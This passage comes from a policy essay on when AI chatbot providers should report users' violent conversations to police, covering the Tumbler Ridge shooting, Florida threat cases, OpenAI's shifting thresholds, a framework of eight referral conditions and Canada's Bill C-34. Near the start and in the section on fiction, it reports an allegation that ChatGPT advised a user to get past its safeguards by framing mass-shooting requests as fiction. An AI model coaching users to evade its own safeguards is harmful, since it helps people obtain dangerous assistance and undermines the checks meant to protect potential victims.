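The plaintiffs also object to ChatGPT's replies. The magazine Mother Jones reported, partly from unnamed sources, that ChatGPT had advised the shooter to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical. In a motion to dismiss the lawsuits, OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. It says ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and suggested she seek professional help more than 500 times, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). OpenAI can use those numbers to answer the charge that ChatGPT assisted her, but the refusals also show that she kept asking,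 which is the kind of pattern reviewers are supposed to look for.

OpenAI later refused to give the conversations to the provincial government and asked a California court to keep them sealed, citing privacy law among other reasons. On December 3, 2026, the judge ordered most of them released, except for passages such as advice on making weapons. She noted that no person or institution in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest. The user is dead, and OpenAI had its own reasons for wanting secrecy, because the conversations are central evidence against it.

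### Two reports and two arrests

The second case followed a breakup. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Flags Former Goldman Sachs Analyst's ChatGPT Murder Threats* (2026) reports that OpenAI flagged a Florida man's threats against his former girlfriend and that a referral to the FBI led to his arrest. APPSO's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026) gives more detail, drawing on the Palm Beach Post and the arrest warrant.

The woman had left him in March 2026. She told him by phone because she feared how he would react in person. She tried to block him, but he kept calling and texting from temporary numbers. He told ChatGPT that he would kill her by the end of the month. He planned to wait outside her gym with flowers and a gun, and to shoot her and then himself if she would not take him back. He also told ChatGPT that she did not know about the threats.

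Software flagged the conversations, OpenAI's staff read them, and the company reported him. About six days before the arrest, the FBI passed the logs to the county sheriff's office, where detectives compared them with texts he had sent the woman. He pleaded guilty to three charges. The judge withheld a formal finding of guilt and gave him eight years' probation, the first two with an ankle monitor. He may not contact her or possess a gun, and he must complete psychological courses.

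In the third case, a 30-year-old Florida woman wrote to Claude on September 26 that she intended to "shoot up" the sheriff's office, according to an arrest report described in Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026). Early the next morning she allegedly mentioned a new gun and a "last chance". Anthropic's software flagged the messages, and reviewers read them and contacted law enforcement. Deputies detained her at home without incident, and the authorities charged her with making a written threat.

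The sheriff later told a television station that the user had said she used AI like a diary. Anthropic has not confirmed how it handled her messages. Claims about what she wrote and what she meant remain allegations until a court rules.

| | Tumbler Ridge | Goldman Sachs analyst | Florida diary |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who flagged it** | OpenAI's software | OpenAI's software | Anthropic's software, according to the arrest report |
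| **Who read it** | Reviewers, and reportedly about a dozen employees in all | Reviewers, then the FBI and detectives | Reviewers, according to the arrest report |
| **What the provider sent** | Nothing before the attack; information about the shooter afterwards | Chat logs, to the FBI | A report of the messages, to law enforcement |
| **Threshold** | Not met, in OpenAI's judgment | Met: OpenAI's threshold for harm to others | Unconfirmed; Anthropic's policy allows disclosure in emergencies that threaten imminent death or injury |
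| **What followed** | Eight people killed | A guilty plea and probation | A criminal charge |

### From a plan to a risk

OpenAI's description of its threshold for reporting users to the police changed between August 2025 and April 2026. The first version appeared two months after the Tumbler Ridge ban, in a long company post about mental health. Al-Sibai quotes that version in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*.

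| When | What reviewers had to find | What OpenAI would do |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" | It "may" refer the case |
| February 2026, explaining the 2025 decision | A "credible and imminent" plan | Refer the case |
| February 2026, revised criteria | Imminent and credible risk, even if the user hasn't discussed target, means and timing | Refer the case |
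| April 2026 | "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others" | Notify the police |

The most important change appears in O'Leary's letter, where she wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible because a dangerous user may not mention whom they will attack, how or when. The April notice repeated this publicly. O'Leary wrote that the company's work with outside experts took place several months earlier, but she did not say when the new criteria took effect, so OpenAI may have adopted them before or after the shooting.

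A reviewer can point to a plan in the text, but judging risk means predicting what a person will do. Under the revised criteria, two reviewers who agree about what a conversation says may still disagree about the risk. "Imminent" has also become harder to apply, because without a date reviewers have to infer urgency from signs such as a new weapon or talk of a last chance. April's wording drops the requirement that the harm be "serious" and "physical", and replaces "may refer" with a statement that OpenAI notifies the police. Users who read the notice can't tell whether the company intended either change to matter.

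The threshold that OpenAI says it applied in 2025 has appeared in two forms. The Standard quotes a company statement about a "credible or imminent plan", while O'Leary wrote "credible and imminent". Read literally, only the first version would cover a believable plan with no date. The difference may be due to loose drafting, but whether the actual rule used "or" matters a great deal to the families.

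O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI would refer the Tumbler Ridge account if it found the same conversations today. If so, the account wasn't referred because of the threshold at the time, not simply because the reviewers lacked evidence. But the company already knew about the killings when it reached this conclusion, and that knowledge makes any warning sign look clearer. A fairer test would ask experts who didn't know the outcome to judge the account's conversations mixed in with hundreds of others from the same period.

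*Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked OpenAI to reassess whether to refer each message it had flagged in the previous year to the RCMP. The results would be useful even if they led to no arrests, because they would show how many more people OpenAI would report to the police under the new criteria.

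### What three outcomes can prove

The analyst's case is the clearest success, but it doesn't support the looser threshold, because he named a victim, a weapon, a place and a deadline and so would have met the older criteria too. His texts to the woman also gave detectives evidence from outside the chat. Nobody can know whether he would have killed her, but the police had good reason to intervene.

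The Florida arrest is weaker evidence that a referral was accurate, because the charge is for the writing itself. The arrest confirms little more than that the police believed she wrote the messages. If deputies had found a new gun and a map of the sheriff's office, that would have been evidence of preparation. A provider that counted every arrest as a correct referral would sometimes be counting the same messages twice, first as the reason for the referral and then as confirmation that it was correct.

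The Tumbler Ridge attack proves that a user below OpenAI's old threshold could go on to kill, but we can't conclude from it that a call to the police would have stopped her. British Columbia argues in its complaint that one telephone call to the RCMP "could have prevented the tragedy". Perhaps it could have, but the attack came more than seven months after the ban, and the outcome would have depended on what officers found in June 2025 and what the law let them do about it.

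The case also says little about how many harmless people a lower threshold would affect. Suppose that a share $r$ of the users in some borderline group will go on to kill, that a police visit prevents the killing with probability $e$, and that each such attacker would kill $d$ people on average. The number of referrals for each life saved is

$$N = \frac{1}{r\,e\,d}$$

With invented values of 1 in 500 for $r$, 0.3 for $e$ and 2 for $d$, it takes about 830 referrals to save one life. If only 1 in 20,000 of these users would kill, it takes about 33,000. We can't tell from news reports which rate is more accurate, since reporters rarely hear about a banned user who did nothing. OpenAI could at least narrow the range by counting the accounts it banned for similar conversations in 2025 and checking court records for a sample of their owners.

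Setting $d$ to 8, as in Tumbler Ridge, would treat one of Canada's worst shootings as typical and make a low threshold look four times as good. The value of $e$ is even less certain because it depends on whether the visit leads to treatment, the removal of a weapon, or only a conversation at the door.

The ban deserves more attention than it has had. It closed the user's account but didn't remove her access to a gun, and she learned from it that OpenAI had noticed her. She then moved to an account that the company wasn't watching. If reviewers think someone is dangerous enough to ban for planning violence but not dangerous enough to report, they could at least keep checking whether that person returns. O'Leary promised better detection of banned users who come back.

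### More than 200 referrals

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, or a little over two a day. The company has more than 900 million users, so this is about one referral for every 4.5 million people, which is far too few for it to be reporting everyone who writes an angry message.

The total still can't show whether the company reports the right people. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI did not break it down by country or agency, compare it with an earlier quarter, or reveal how many referrals led to arrests or charges. OpenAI also gave no error rate and no count of the conversations that staff reviewed. Without that count, 200 referrals could mean, for example, that staff report half of the conversations they review (200 of 400) or one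 in 2,000 (200 of 400,000).

According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, government agencies sent the company 28 emergency requests for user data from January to June 2026. In the following three months, OpenAI made more than seven times as many referrals on its own initiative. Although the periods differ, OpenAI now seems to approach the authorities in emergencies far more often than they approach it. A police officer who makes an emergency request already has a suspicion from another source, whereas a referral begins with OpenAI's own reading of a chat.

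OpenAI wrote that its referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to two news stories. One was about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. The other was about a Brazilian farmer who allegedly talked to ChatGPT for two months about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the farmer for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. He denies guilt through his lawyer.

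The referral may well have prevented a murder, but nobody has proved it, and the company selected these two stories from more than 200. The route also matters. A Brazilian's conversation with an American chatbot went to the American federal police before any Brazilian official saw it. OpenAI has promised direct contacts with law enforcement in Canada, which would at least shorten the route there.

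OpenAI has committed to publishing a Community Safety Report every six months. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the first will appear in early 2027. According to Rijo, it will cover July to December 2026 and include anonymised examples and "relevant data", but OpenAI has not committed to particular measures. An error rate will be hard to define, because if police visit a user and find no weapon, the referral may have been wrong or may have come before the user obtained one. OpenAI could avoid much of that difficulty by publishing what police reported back in each case and the number of cases in which they did not report back.

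### What potential victims can claim

The analyst's former girlfriend was also an information subject, though privacy debates usually focus on what the user has to lose. The conversations described where she exercised and how she might die, and the analyst knew she was unaware of them. She had no chance to accept or refuse that secrecy. If his consent alone decided whether the information could be shared, he could veto her chance to protect her own life.

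Her claim is strong because contextual integrity involves weighing a flow's effects on everyone it affects. It is easy to miss in surveys such as Tran and colleagues', whose participants judged only as users. The farmer's son has an even stronger claim, if the accusation is true. An eight-year-old can't notice the danger, move out or ask a court for protection, and the parent who would normally do these things for him is the alleged threat.

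Chatbot conversations also have purposes beyond keeping users comfortable. People value a chatbot partly because they can admit an ugly thought to it and perhaps be talked out of acting on it. Confidentiality serves that purpose while someone is struggling with the thought, but much less once he has chosen a weapon and a date and ChatGPT's replies haven't changed his mind. Similar reasoning supports doctors' reports of infectious disease, which Nissenbaum accepts. A chatbot's purposes are less settled than a clinic's, but helping somebody prepare a murder would be a strange purpose for confidentiality to protect.

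A referral may benefit the person reported. The analyst had planned to kill himself too, and he is now on probation under an order that includes psychological help, which is better for him than either of the endings he described. Not every referral will end this well, but the user's interests and the victim's aren't always opposed.

Once employees have read a conversation, not reporting it to the police also protects less of the user's privacy than it seems to. By the time OpenAI decided whether to report the Tumbler Ridge user, software had scanned her conversations, staff had read them and she had lost her account. She had already lost much of her privacy, and the people in danger had gained nothing from it. This argument has a limit, because the police can search a house or lock someone up, which a reviewer at OpenAI can't do. Still, a provider that reads conversations to find dangerous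 people needs a reason for not reporting the ones it finds.

OpenAI denies that it has the special duty to warn that a psychotherapist has when a patient threatens a particular person. Whatever the courts decide about that duty, the moral case for warning the intended victim is that the company knows about the danger and the victim doesn't. That reason applies whether or not a chatbot counts as a therapist.

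A warning could also go to someone other than the police, such as a parent. OpenAI did not yet notify parents about bans over violence when it banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account, and the family might not have linked their accounts anyway. But the shooter's mother was among those killed, so a notice to her would also have warned a potential victim.

### Mistakes, fiction and private words as evidence

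The potential victim's claim is strongest when the danger is real, but a provider often can't tell whether it is. Fiction is the hardest case because a novelist who asks how a school shooter would get past a locked door may use almost the same words as an attacker. If Mother Jones is right, ChatGPT taught the Tumbler Ridge shooter to use fiction as a disguise. Reviewers can't dismiss a conversation just because the user calls it a story, but if they ignore that label, they will report people who really are writing fiction.

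Details usually help reviewers distinguish a real plan from fiction or venting. A user who gives a former partner's real name, her gym and a date is probably not writing fiction. The revised criteria let reviewers refer a user without such details. OpenAI hopes this will catch the next person who plans violence without disclosing them, but these are also the referrals most likely to involve someone who was only angry for an evening. Other conversations in the account sometimes contain better evidence, such as months of drafts with the same characters, but the more a referral depends on searching for it, the more of an innocent person's private conversations reviewers have to read.

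A mistaken referral can do serious harm. Al-Sibai collected objections to the August 2025 policy, including that police often make a mental health crisis worse. Someone could also impersonate an enemy and type threats into ChatGPT to provoke a police raid, a form of the hoax known as swatting. OpenAI told the Globe and Mail that too many referrals could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a post critical of the company by the plaintiffs' law firm Edelson. This is a good argument, although it is self-serving because it explains a decision OpenAI now regrets.

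Experience with other automated reports supports some of these fears. Cheon and colleagues cite a 2019 warning by Marks that suicide detection on social media can lead to confrontations with police and unnecessary hospital stays. They also cite a 2024 study by Grossman and colleagues of reports about child sexual abuse material, which found that many reports were of poor quality and that police received more than they could handle. OpenAI alone sent 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. Referrals over violence are far fewer, but a law that required companies to report every conversation about a possible crime could push them towards that number, which would leave investigators less time for someone like the analyst.

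OpenAI also faces much stronger pressure to report too often than to report too rarely. Survivors, families and a provincial government are suing it over one missed referral. Someone who gets a needless police visit may never learn which company reported them, and is unlikely to attract a government's support. Managers will tend to avoid the mistake that leads to a lawsuit. That doesn't make the lawsuits wrong, but it is a reason to publish error rates before lowering the threshold again.

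The Florida case raises a separate objection, because the authorities used the messages to punish as well as to prevent. If the allegations are accurate, the referral is easy to defend, since Claude's user described a target, mentioned a gun and suggested that time was short. Officers had to take that seriously and first find out whether she could act on what she wrote. Whether the state should then prosecute her for the words is a different question. If she really treated Claude as a diary, she wasn't addressing them to another person. The sheriff's office learned of them only because Anthropic passed them on.

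Prosecutors could answer that they can't ignore a threat of mass murder just because the writer made it in private. That is persuasive if other evidence shows an intention to act, as the harassing texts did in the analyst's case. A charge based on the chat alone punishes somebody for what she confided and gives other people with violent thoughts a reason to keep quiet. Officers could still assess her, remove a weapon where the law allows, or arrange treatment without charging her for what she wrote.

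When a chat becomes evidence, the court needs the chatbot's replies as well as the user's messages. The Brazilian farmer's lawyer argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what his client typed. OpenAI may have an explanation, and a defence lawyer has reason to complain. But a message can read very differently if the chatbot proposed the scenario, asked for the next scene or encouraged the user to go on. The judge in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits called ChatGPT's responses "a central issue". A provider that chooses which parts of a chat to hand over also has an interest in how its own product's replies look, so a referral that may lead to a prosecution should include them.

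## Eight conditions for reporting a user, and what company policies disclose

OpenAI could decide on its own to change its threshold for calling the police, because US federal law permits companies to report threats of violence but doesn't require them to. Each provider therefore writes its own rules. Cheon and colleagues have made the most thorough attempt to work out what those rules should be. They used contextual integrity to derive eight conditions for a justified referral, and in October 2026 they checked how fully six American companies' policies disclose such conditions.

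They leave out answers to warrants, alerts to parents, and reports that began with a public post or another user's tip.

The conditions rest on their ethical baseline that any use of a conversation other than producing replies needs a justification. The result is an argument about what companies owe users, and it doesn't show what users accept.

### Rules borrowed from counselling and email

Because chatbots have few settled norms, Cheon and colleagues compare them with three older settings that already have rules for passing information on: therapy, email and social media. People admit dangerous thoughts to a therapist, as they do to a chatbot, but a therapist has a professional duty to keep those thoughts confidential. Emails sit on a company's servers, as chats do, but people write them to another person. Companies also store and monitor social media posts, but people write posts for others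 to read.

That last difference leads them to set posts aside and take their safeguards from counselling and private messages. Three sets of American rules supply most of the detail:

- **Health privacy.** The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) lets health professionals disclose patient information to prevent a serious and imminent threat to someone's health or safety. They must act in good faith, share no more than necessary, and tell somebody who can reduce the danger, who may be the intended victim.
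- **Stored messages.** Under the Stored Communications Act, the police mainly need a warrant to read messages that a company holds. In an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury, the company may volunteer what relates to the emergency if it believes in good faith that the matter can't wait.
- **Psychotherapy in California.** A psychotherapist may disclose information to prevent a serious and imminent threat to a reasonably foreseeable victim. A separate provision covers the therapist's duty to protect a reasonably identifiable victim when a patient makes a serious threat of physical violence.

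Cheon and colleagues use the Stored Communications Act only for comparison and don't settle whether it applies to chatbots. They also leave out its exception for protecting the provider's own rights or property, because it serves the company rather than the person in danger.

Someone who saw chats as more like posts than counselling would set much looser conditions, because companies already police posts under their own rules. The comparison with counselling is also weak because a reviewer has only a stranger's transcript and can't ask what the user meant, as a therapist could. Cheon and colleagues respond by asking more of companies than the law requires of therapists, including published criteria.

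The rules are also all American, but OpenAI's best-known decisions include one about a Canadian and one about a Brazilian. No company document in the study mentioned different criteria for different countries.

### The eight conditions

Each condition is required, presumptive, or recommended. A referral that fails a required condition cannot be justified. One that fails a presumptive condition can be justified only by an exception that the company published in advance. Recommended conditions protect users further, but a referral can be justified without meeting them.

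| Condition | What it demands | Strength | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Serious harm to life or physical safety | Required | All three sets of rules reserve disclosure for serious harm |
| Imminence | The harm is about to happen | Presumptive | A report is more likely to prevent harm and less likely to rest on speculation, but a strict rule would miss an armed user who has set no date |
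| Identifiable target | A person, place or group is apparent | Presumptive | The same reasons apply, and only the California rules demand it |
| Judgment | A decision based on facts in the conversation, human review, and publication of the facts that decide a referral | Required | Software makes mistakes, somebody should be responsible, and an arrest is hard to undo |
| Recipient | Only risks to others go to the police; self-harm goes to crisis or emergency services | Recommended | Fear of coercion can stop people from seeking help, but HIPAA permits telling the police about self-harm |
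| Minimum information | The company discloses what types of information it sends, and sends only what is necessary | Required | A whole transcript exposes private matters that have nothing to do with the danger |
| Later use | The state separately controls punishment for the conversation itself | Recommended, for the state | Punishment is a different purpose from prevention |
| Notice | Criteria and procedures published in advance; the user told after the danger has passed | Required in advance, recommended afterwards | Users should be able to foresee and contest a referral, but early notice could defeat its purpose |

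Without the recommended conditions, the framework reduces to a short formula. A referral is justified only if

$$S \wedge J \wedge M \wedge N \wedge \big((I \wedge T) \vee E\big)$$

Here $S$ is severity, $J$ is judgment, $M$ is minimum information, $N$ is advance notice, $I$ is imminence, $T$ is an identifiable target, and $E$ is the published exception. The symbol $\wedge$ means "and", and $\vee$ means "or".

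Under the formula, a company could report suicidal users to the police and still meet every required condition, because the preference for crisis services is only a recommendation. A more serious problem is that the formula rules out referrals that almost anyone would approve. No company in the study had published the facts that decide a referral, so $J$ fails for all of them. Taken literally, the formula implies that OpenAI was not justified even in reporting the man who planned to shoot his former girlfriend outside her gym.

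Cheon and colleagues don't draw that conclusion or judge individual referrals. But the problem comes from mixing conditions on a company's policy with conditions on a particular report. A company is at fault if it keeps its criteria secret, but the woman's claim to protection shouldn't depend on whether it has published them.

The strengths also follow the law less closely than the table might suggest. Cheon and colleagues base them partly on how far the three sets of rules agree. But they classify imminence as only presumptive, although all three sets require it in some form, and human review as required, although none of the sets requires it. They give other reasons for both choices and acknowledge that agreement doesn't settle how strong a condition should be. The eight conditions are best read as a moral argument that uses legal precedents.

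### One user, four messages

The exception, $E$, covers a user who is clearly preparing an attack but hasn't said when or against whom. The weapon and the preparations must be concrete. A person must also have confirmed that the user intends an attack and could realistically carry it out.

Suppose a man called Neil loses his job at a warehouse and writes to a chatbot about it for several weeks. Early on, he writes that he could kill everyone who works there. The threat is to life, but nothing suggests a weapon, a plan or a date, and the surrounding messages are about unpaid bills and a manager he hates. Cheon and colleagues would not refer him, but the provider could point him to counselling if he needs help.

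Two weeks later Neil writes that he has bought a rifle and that "people are going to pay". He doesn't say who or when. The ordinary conditions still aren't met, but the exception may apply if a reviewer reads the surrounding messages and concludes that he means it and could do it. The exception wouldn't apply if he had bought the rifle for the hunting season, however much he complained about work in other chats.

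The following Friday, Neil writes that he will shoot his old manager when the shift ends that night. Now the danger is serious, imminent and aimed at a known person, so the provider should call the police. It would pass on the threat, Neil's identity and what it knows about the manager, but not Neil's messages about debt.

Neil then adds that he will shoot himself afterwards. Cheon and colleagues would tell the police only about the danger to the manager, and would tell a crisis service about the danger to Neil. That seems too strict here, because officers who are about to confront an armed man need to know that he expects to die, for his sake as well as theirs.

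OpenAI's revised criteria might have let it refer Neil earlier, because they cover users who haven't discussed the target, the means or the timing. The exception doesn't require a target or a date, but it does require evidence of means. That is a good requirement because one reviewer can point to a mention of a rifle and a second can check it. Whether the exception would have covered the Tumbler Ridge shooter depends on what she wrote about preparations. The conversations that a judge ordered released in December may show this.

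### Punishment and notice after a referral

Cheon and colleagues propose that a judge should review the case before the state punishes a user for the conversation itself, so that punishment is controlled separately from prevention. The judge could ask whether the referral met the conditions on severity, imminence, target and judgment, and whether the user did anything beyond writing. They borrow from American rules on drug and alcohol treatment, under which nobody may use a patient's records against them in criminal proceedings without consent or a court order.

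If the police found Neil outside the warehouse with a loaded rifle, prosecutors could use his messages as evidence under the ordinary rules. If the police found nothing and prosecutors charged him only for the messages, they would need the judge's approval first. This review would also have applied to the Florida woman who told Claude that she would attack a sheriff's office. Her case may also raise a narrower legal question, because some laws against threats assume that another person received the threat, or at least could have seen it.

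This proposal is moderate because it gives chats no immunity and leaves the police free to act on a warning. One gap is that the police could still use a chat to get a warrant to search the user's home, which can be a severe intrusion even if no charge follows.

The condition on telling users afterwards that they were reported is weaker than it should be. Cheon and colleagues recommend this notice but don't require it, because no rule they examined requires a company to give it unasked. Under HIPAA, patients can get a list of disclosures, but they have to ask. Cheon and colleagues would also let a company delay or omit the notice if it would obstruct an investigation or increase the danger, as long as the company records its reasons.

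But one of their reasons for requiring advance notice is that users must be able to contest a referral, which they can't do if they never hear about it. Once the police have cleared someone, most of the reasons for secrecy no longer apply. That person may also be the only one who can explain what the reviewers misread. Notice after a referral should at least be the default, with the same grounds for delay.

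### What six companies disclose

For their audit, Cheon and colleagues analysed 27 public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, including privacy policies, terms of use and safety notices. Three evaluators, all co-authors, judged each company on eight points: the first six conditions, advance notice, and notice after a referral. They left out control of later use because that is a task for the state.

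| Company | Risks that can lead to a referral | Who decides | Named recipient | Information passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others | Trained staff | Police, but not for self-harm | Types named, no limit |
| Microsoft | Emergencies threatening death or serious injury; crimes against the company, its staff or its customers | Not stated | Police | Types named, "limited information" |
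| Meta | A list of situations that includes emergencies, fraud and threats to Meta's property | Not stated | Police, government bodies and others | Not stated |
| Anthropic | Serious harm to any person or to property | Not stated | Police, government bodies and others | Types named, no limit |
| xAI | Threats to rights, property or personal safety | Not stated | None | Types named, no limit |
| Google | Harm to rights, property or safety | Not stated | None | Only "personal information" |

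None of the six companies requires an identifiable target, lists the facts that decide a referral, or promises to tell users afterwards. OpenAI comes closest to publishing its criteria, but it only mentions "structured criteria" for assessing risk and does not reveal them. Five of the companies have a principle of telling users when a government requests their data, and Google will do so after an emergency if it learns that the emergency has passed. But no company applies that practice to referrals it starts itself.

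Some entries depend on how one reads a document. Microsoft's limits come from a company-wide question-and-answer page, and nothing on it confirms that they apply to its chatbot, Copilot. Anthropic mentions "imminent physical harm or death" in its policy on government requests, so the evaluators didn't count those words as a limit on the company's own referrals. If those words do apply to its own referrals, emergencies are one stated ground for a referral, but Anthropic's consumer terms still reserve the right to report users "at our sole discretion".

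OpenAI gets credit in the table for not referring self-harm cases to the police because it said in August 2025 that it was "currently" not doing so. It later announced that it might involve the police in rare cases of acute distress among users under 18, but the 27 documents don't include that announcement. The table's entry is therefore too generous for teenagers.

The evaluators were unanimous on 41 of the 48 final judgments, but this is less reassuring than it sounds. They agreed on all 30 judgments about imminence, target, judgment, recipient and later notice, where many of the documents contain little to argue about. They were unanimous on only 11 of the 18 judgments about severity, minimum information and advance notice.

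The audit also can't show how companies behave. According to the arrest report in the Florida case, Anthropic's reviewers read the woman's messages before the company contacted the authorities, though Anthropic doesn't mention in its policies that a person decides. Its practice may be better than its policy. A company could also publish good criteria and ignore them. OpenAI leads the table because it discloses the most, but the table doesn't measure whether it reports the right people.

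### Which OpenAI document counts

Even OpenAI's lead depends on which of two company documents one considers. In its April 2026 safety notice, OpenAI wrote that it notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. In its much broader American privacy policy, updated in September, OpenAI reserves the right to share personal data with governments to protect its own rights or property, or if it decides "in our sole discretion" that someone has broken its terms.

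OpenAI could refer a user who threatened to leak its source code under its privacy policy, but not under the notice. It doesn't explain which one prevails. Cheon and colleagues adopt the rule that a provision specifically about referrals overrides a general one, which makes OpenAI the only company that limits referrals to imminent danger to people. If the privacy policy prevails, no company limits referrals in this way.

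In the first round, all three evaluators took the broad privacy policy as the real scope of OpenAI's referrals, so they agreed that OpenAI had not narrowed that scope. After the study adopted its rule about specific provisions, they judged the same points again and all agreed that OpenAI had narrowed it. Because they were unanimous both times, their agreement shows only that they applied the rule consistently, not that the rule is correct. Cheon and colleagues acknowledge this and print both sets of results.

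The rule is a reasonable guess about what OpenAI's staff do. Companies need a general clause for matters such as fraud, and a detailed notice about violence probably describes the handling of violent chats more accurately. But a user who wanted to complain about a referral would find that the later document permits it. OpenAI could fix this by stating in the privacy policy that referrals of conversations follow the safety notice. If the notice describes what OpenAI already does, this would not require it to change its practice.

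### The Tarasoff case and a duty to warn

The eight conditions determine when a company may report someone, but not when it must. A provider could publish perfect criteria and never refer anyone without violating any of the conditions. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) starts from the potential victim's perspective and argues that AI companies should sometimes have a legal duty to act.

The model is a California case in which Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his doctors that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. They alerted the campus police, who questioned him, found him rational and let him go after he promised to stay away from her. He killed her, and her parents sued. In 1976 the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect others when a patient poses a serious danger of violence to a reasonably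 identifiable victim. The duty also applies if the therapist did not recognise the danger but should have.

California put the duty into a statute in 1985, and therapists there now meet it by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. Lior counts 29 states that impose a duty to warn or protect, 17 that permit a therapist to warn, and four that do neither.

The case also shows that calling the police may not be enough. The doctors called them, but nobody warned Tarasoff, and she died. An AI company that follows its own policy and calls the police may also leave the intended victim unaware of the threat. Sometimes the company has no way to reach the victim, but if a user has named his former partner and her gym, the company or the police could try to warn her.

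In a shorter article for Fortune, Lior (2026) proposes a limited duty for AI companies that would apply only after software flags a user and a person reviews the case. Lior suggests that courts could begin with the most serious and credible threats. A court would then ask what the company knew and whether it responded reasonably, and could avoid some of the harder argument over whether a chatbot is a defective product.

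Both proposals start from the fact that AI companies owe users less confidentiality than therapists do. Cheon and colleagues argue that companies need extra safeguards because they lack a professional duty, whereas Lior argues that their weaker promise of confidentiality makes a duty to warn easier to justify.

Lior's argument works as a prediction about courts but is weak as a claim about privacy. Users have little legal protection largely because the law hasn't adapted to chatbots, a criticism Lior mentions. Using that lack of protection as a reason for more disclosure would be circular, much like using old practices to justify themselves, which Diamantis feared. The danger to the victim is a better reason for disclosure, and it would apply even if chats were as confidential as therapy.

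Lior acknowledges other difficulties. Even trained therapists predict violence poorly, and moderators have less expertise. Violent language is common online, so mistaken reports would be common too. In many chats no victim is identifiable, so it is unclear to whom the company owes the duty. A broad duty could also encourage surveillance, or lead companies to stop monitoring so that they know nothing, though Lior expects courts to reject such deliberate ignorance.

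The narrow version may encourage companies to leave flags unread to reduce their liability, since the duty begins only when a person reads a flagged chat. Lior describes a lawsuit against Google by the father of Jonathan Gavalas, who died by suicide after what the complaint calls a romantic relationship with Gemini. The complaint alleges that Google's systems flagged the account 38 times in five weeks and that the company never restricted it. Lior uses the case to show why a duty is needed, but doesn't mention anyone reading those flags. If nobody did, the narrow duty might not have applied. A better trigger would also include flags that a reasonable company would have had someone read.

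The two proposals can be combined. A company would have to act when the danger is serious, imminent and aimed at an identifiable person, as it was with Neil on the Friday. It could choose whether to act when the only signs of danger were his rifle and the vague threat. Reviewers would then have no legal duty to act in the cases they are most likely to get wrong.

### Canada's bill

In June 2026, four months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the Canadian government introduced *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026), the Safe Social Media Act, which covers chatbots. The bill would require a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, to issue guidelines on when a company "should" notify the RCMP, but it would not require companies to report users to the police.

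The guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. This low threshold meets the condition on severity, but it requires only suspicion of a risk, not evidence of a plan, an imminent threat or an identifiable target. The Commission could choose narrower guidelines, and it would have to consider privacy and freedom of expression.

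The bill would do more about disclosure. Chatbot companies would have to give the Commission their criteria, "if any", for notifying the police, along with the number of notifications, the agencies notified and the circumstances. They would also have to publish a version without the circumstances or anything else that could prejudice an investigation. They could withhold confidential technical information from that version, so the public might see less of the criteria than the Commission does. Even so, companies would have to reveal some of what the audit found missing.

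Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian advocacy group, warns in an Epoch Times article that vague duties and large penalties will push companies to report too much. The maximum fine is 5% of a company's global revenue or $20 million, whichever is greater, according to *Bill C-34* (2026), a summary by the law firm Torys. But the bill's first-reading text attaches no duty to the police guidelines, so any pressure to report would be indirect.

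Neilson also objects to the requirement that a chatbot interrupt the conversation when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to seriously hurt someone, and direct the user to a human-staffed crisis service. He is right that this requires software that looks for such statements. However, he describes the requirement as referring conversations to a service that might include the RCMP. Under the bill, the chatbot refers the user to the service, and the conversation isn't shared unless the user contacts it.

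Critics of a binding duty to report make a stronger case about its side effects. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy argues that it would require large-scale surveillance of private chats and would work only as a last resort, after safer design had failed. *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, an essay from the Canadian think tank CIGI, predicts that companies would send the police many ambiguous messages to protect themselves. It points out that the police already knew about the Tumbler Ridge shooter's mental health crises and the guns in her home, while OpenAI had only the chats. That is a fair warning about what a company can judge alone, but it is also a reason to report, because officers who knew about the guns might have read the chats differently.

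A legal duty to report might not have led OpenAI to report the user. Emily Laidlaw of the University of Calgary told reporters that a legal threshold would probably not "differ very much" from the policy OpenAI said it had, according to CKOM, a Canadian radio station. If Parliament had required companies to report credible and imminent plans, OpenAI could still have decided not to report in June 2025 without breaking the law.

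The bill is still some way from taking effect. In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, Geist (2026) criticises the government for leaving dozens of key issues to later regulations. Torys notes that these include how many users a service needs before the rules apply. On December 5, MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported that the House heritage committee had one day of public testimony left and would consider amendments in the new year.

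Parliament could usefully amend the bill to require chatbot companies to tell a user about a referral once the police have closed the case without charges. When a social media company tells a user what it did about flagged content, the bill forbids it to mention a report to the police. The sections on chatbots contain no such ban, but they don't require notice either.

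## Monitoring the model's reasoning

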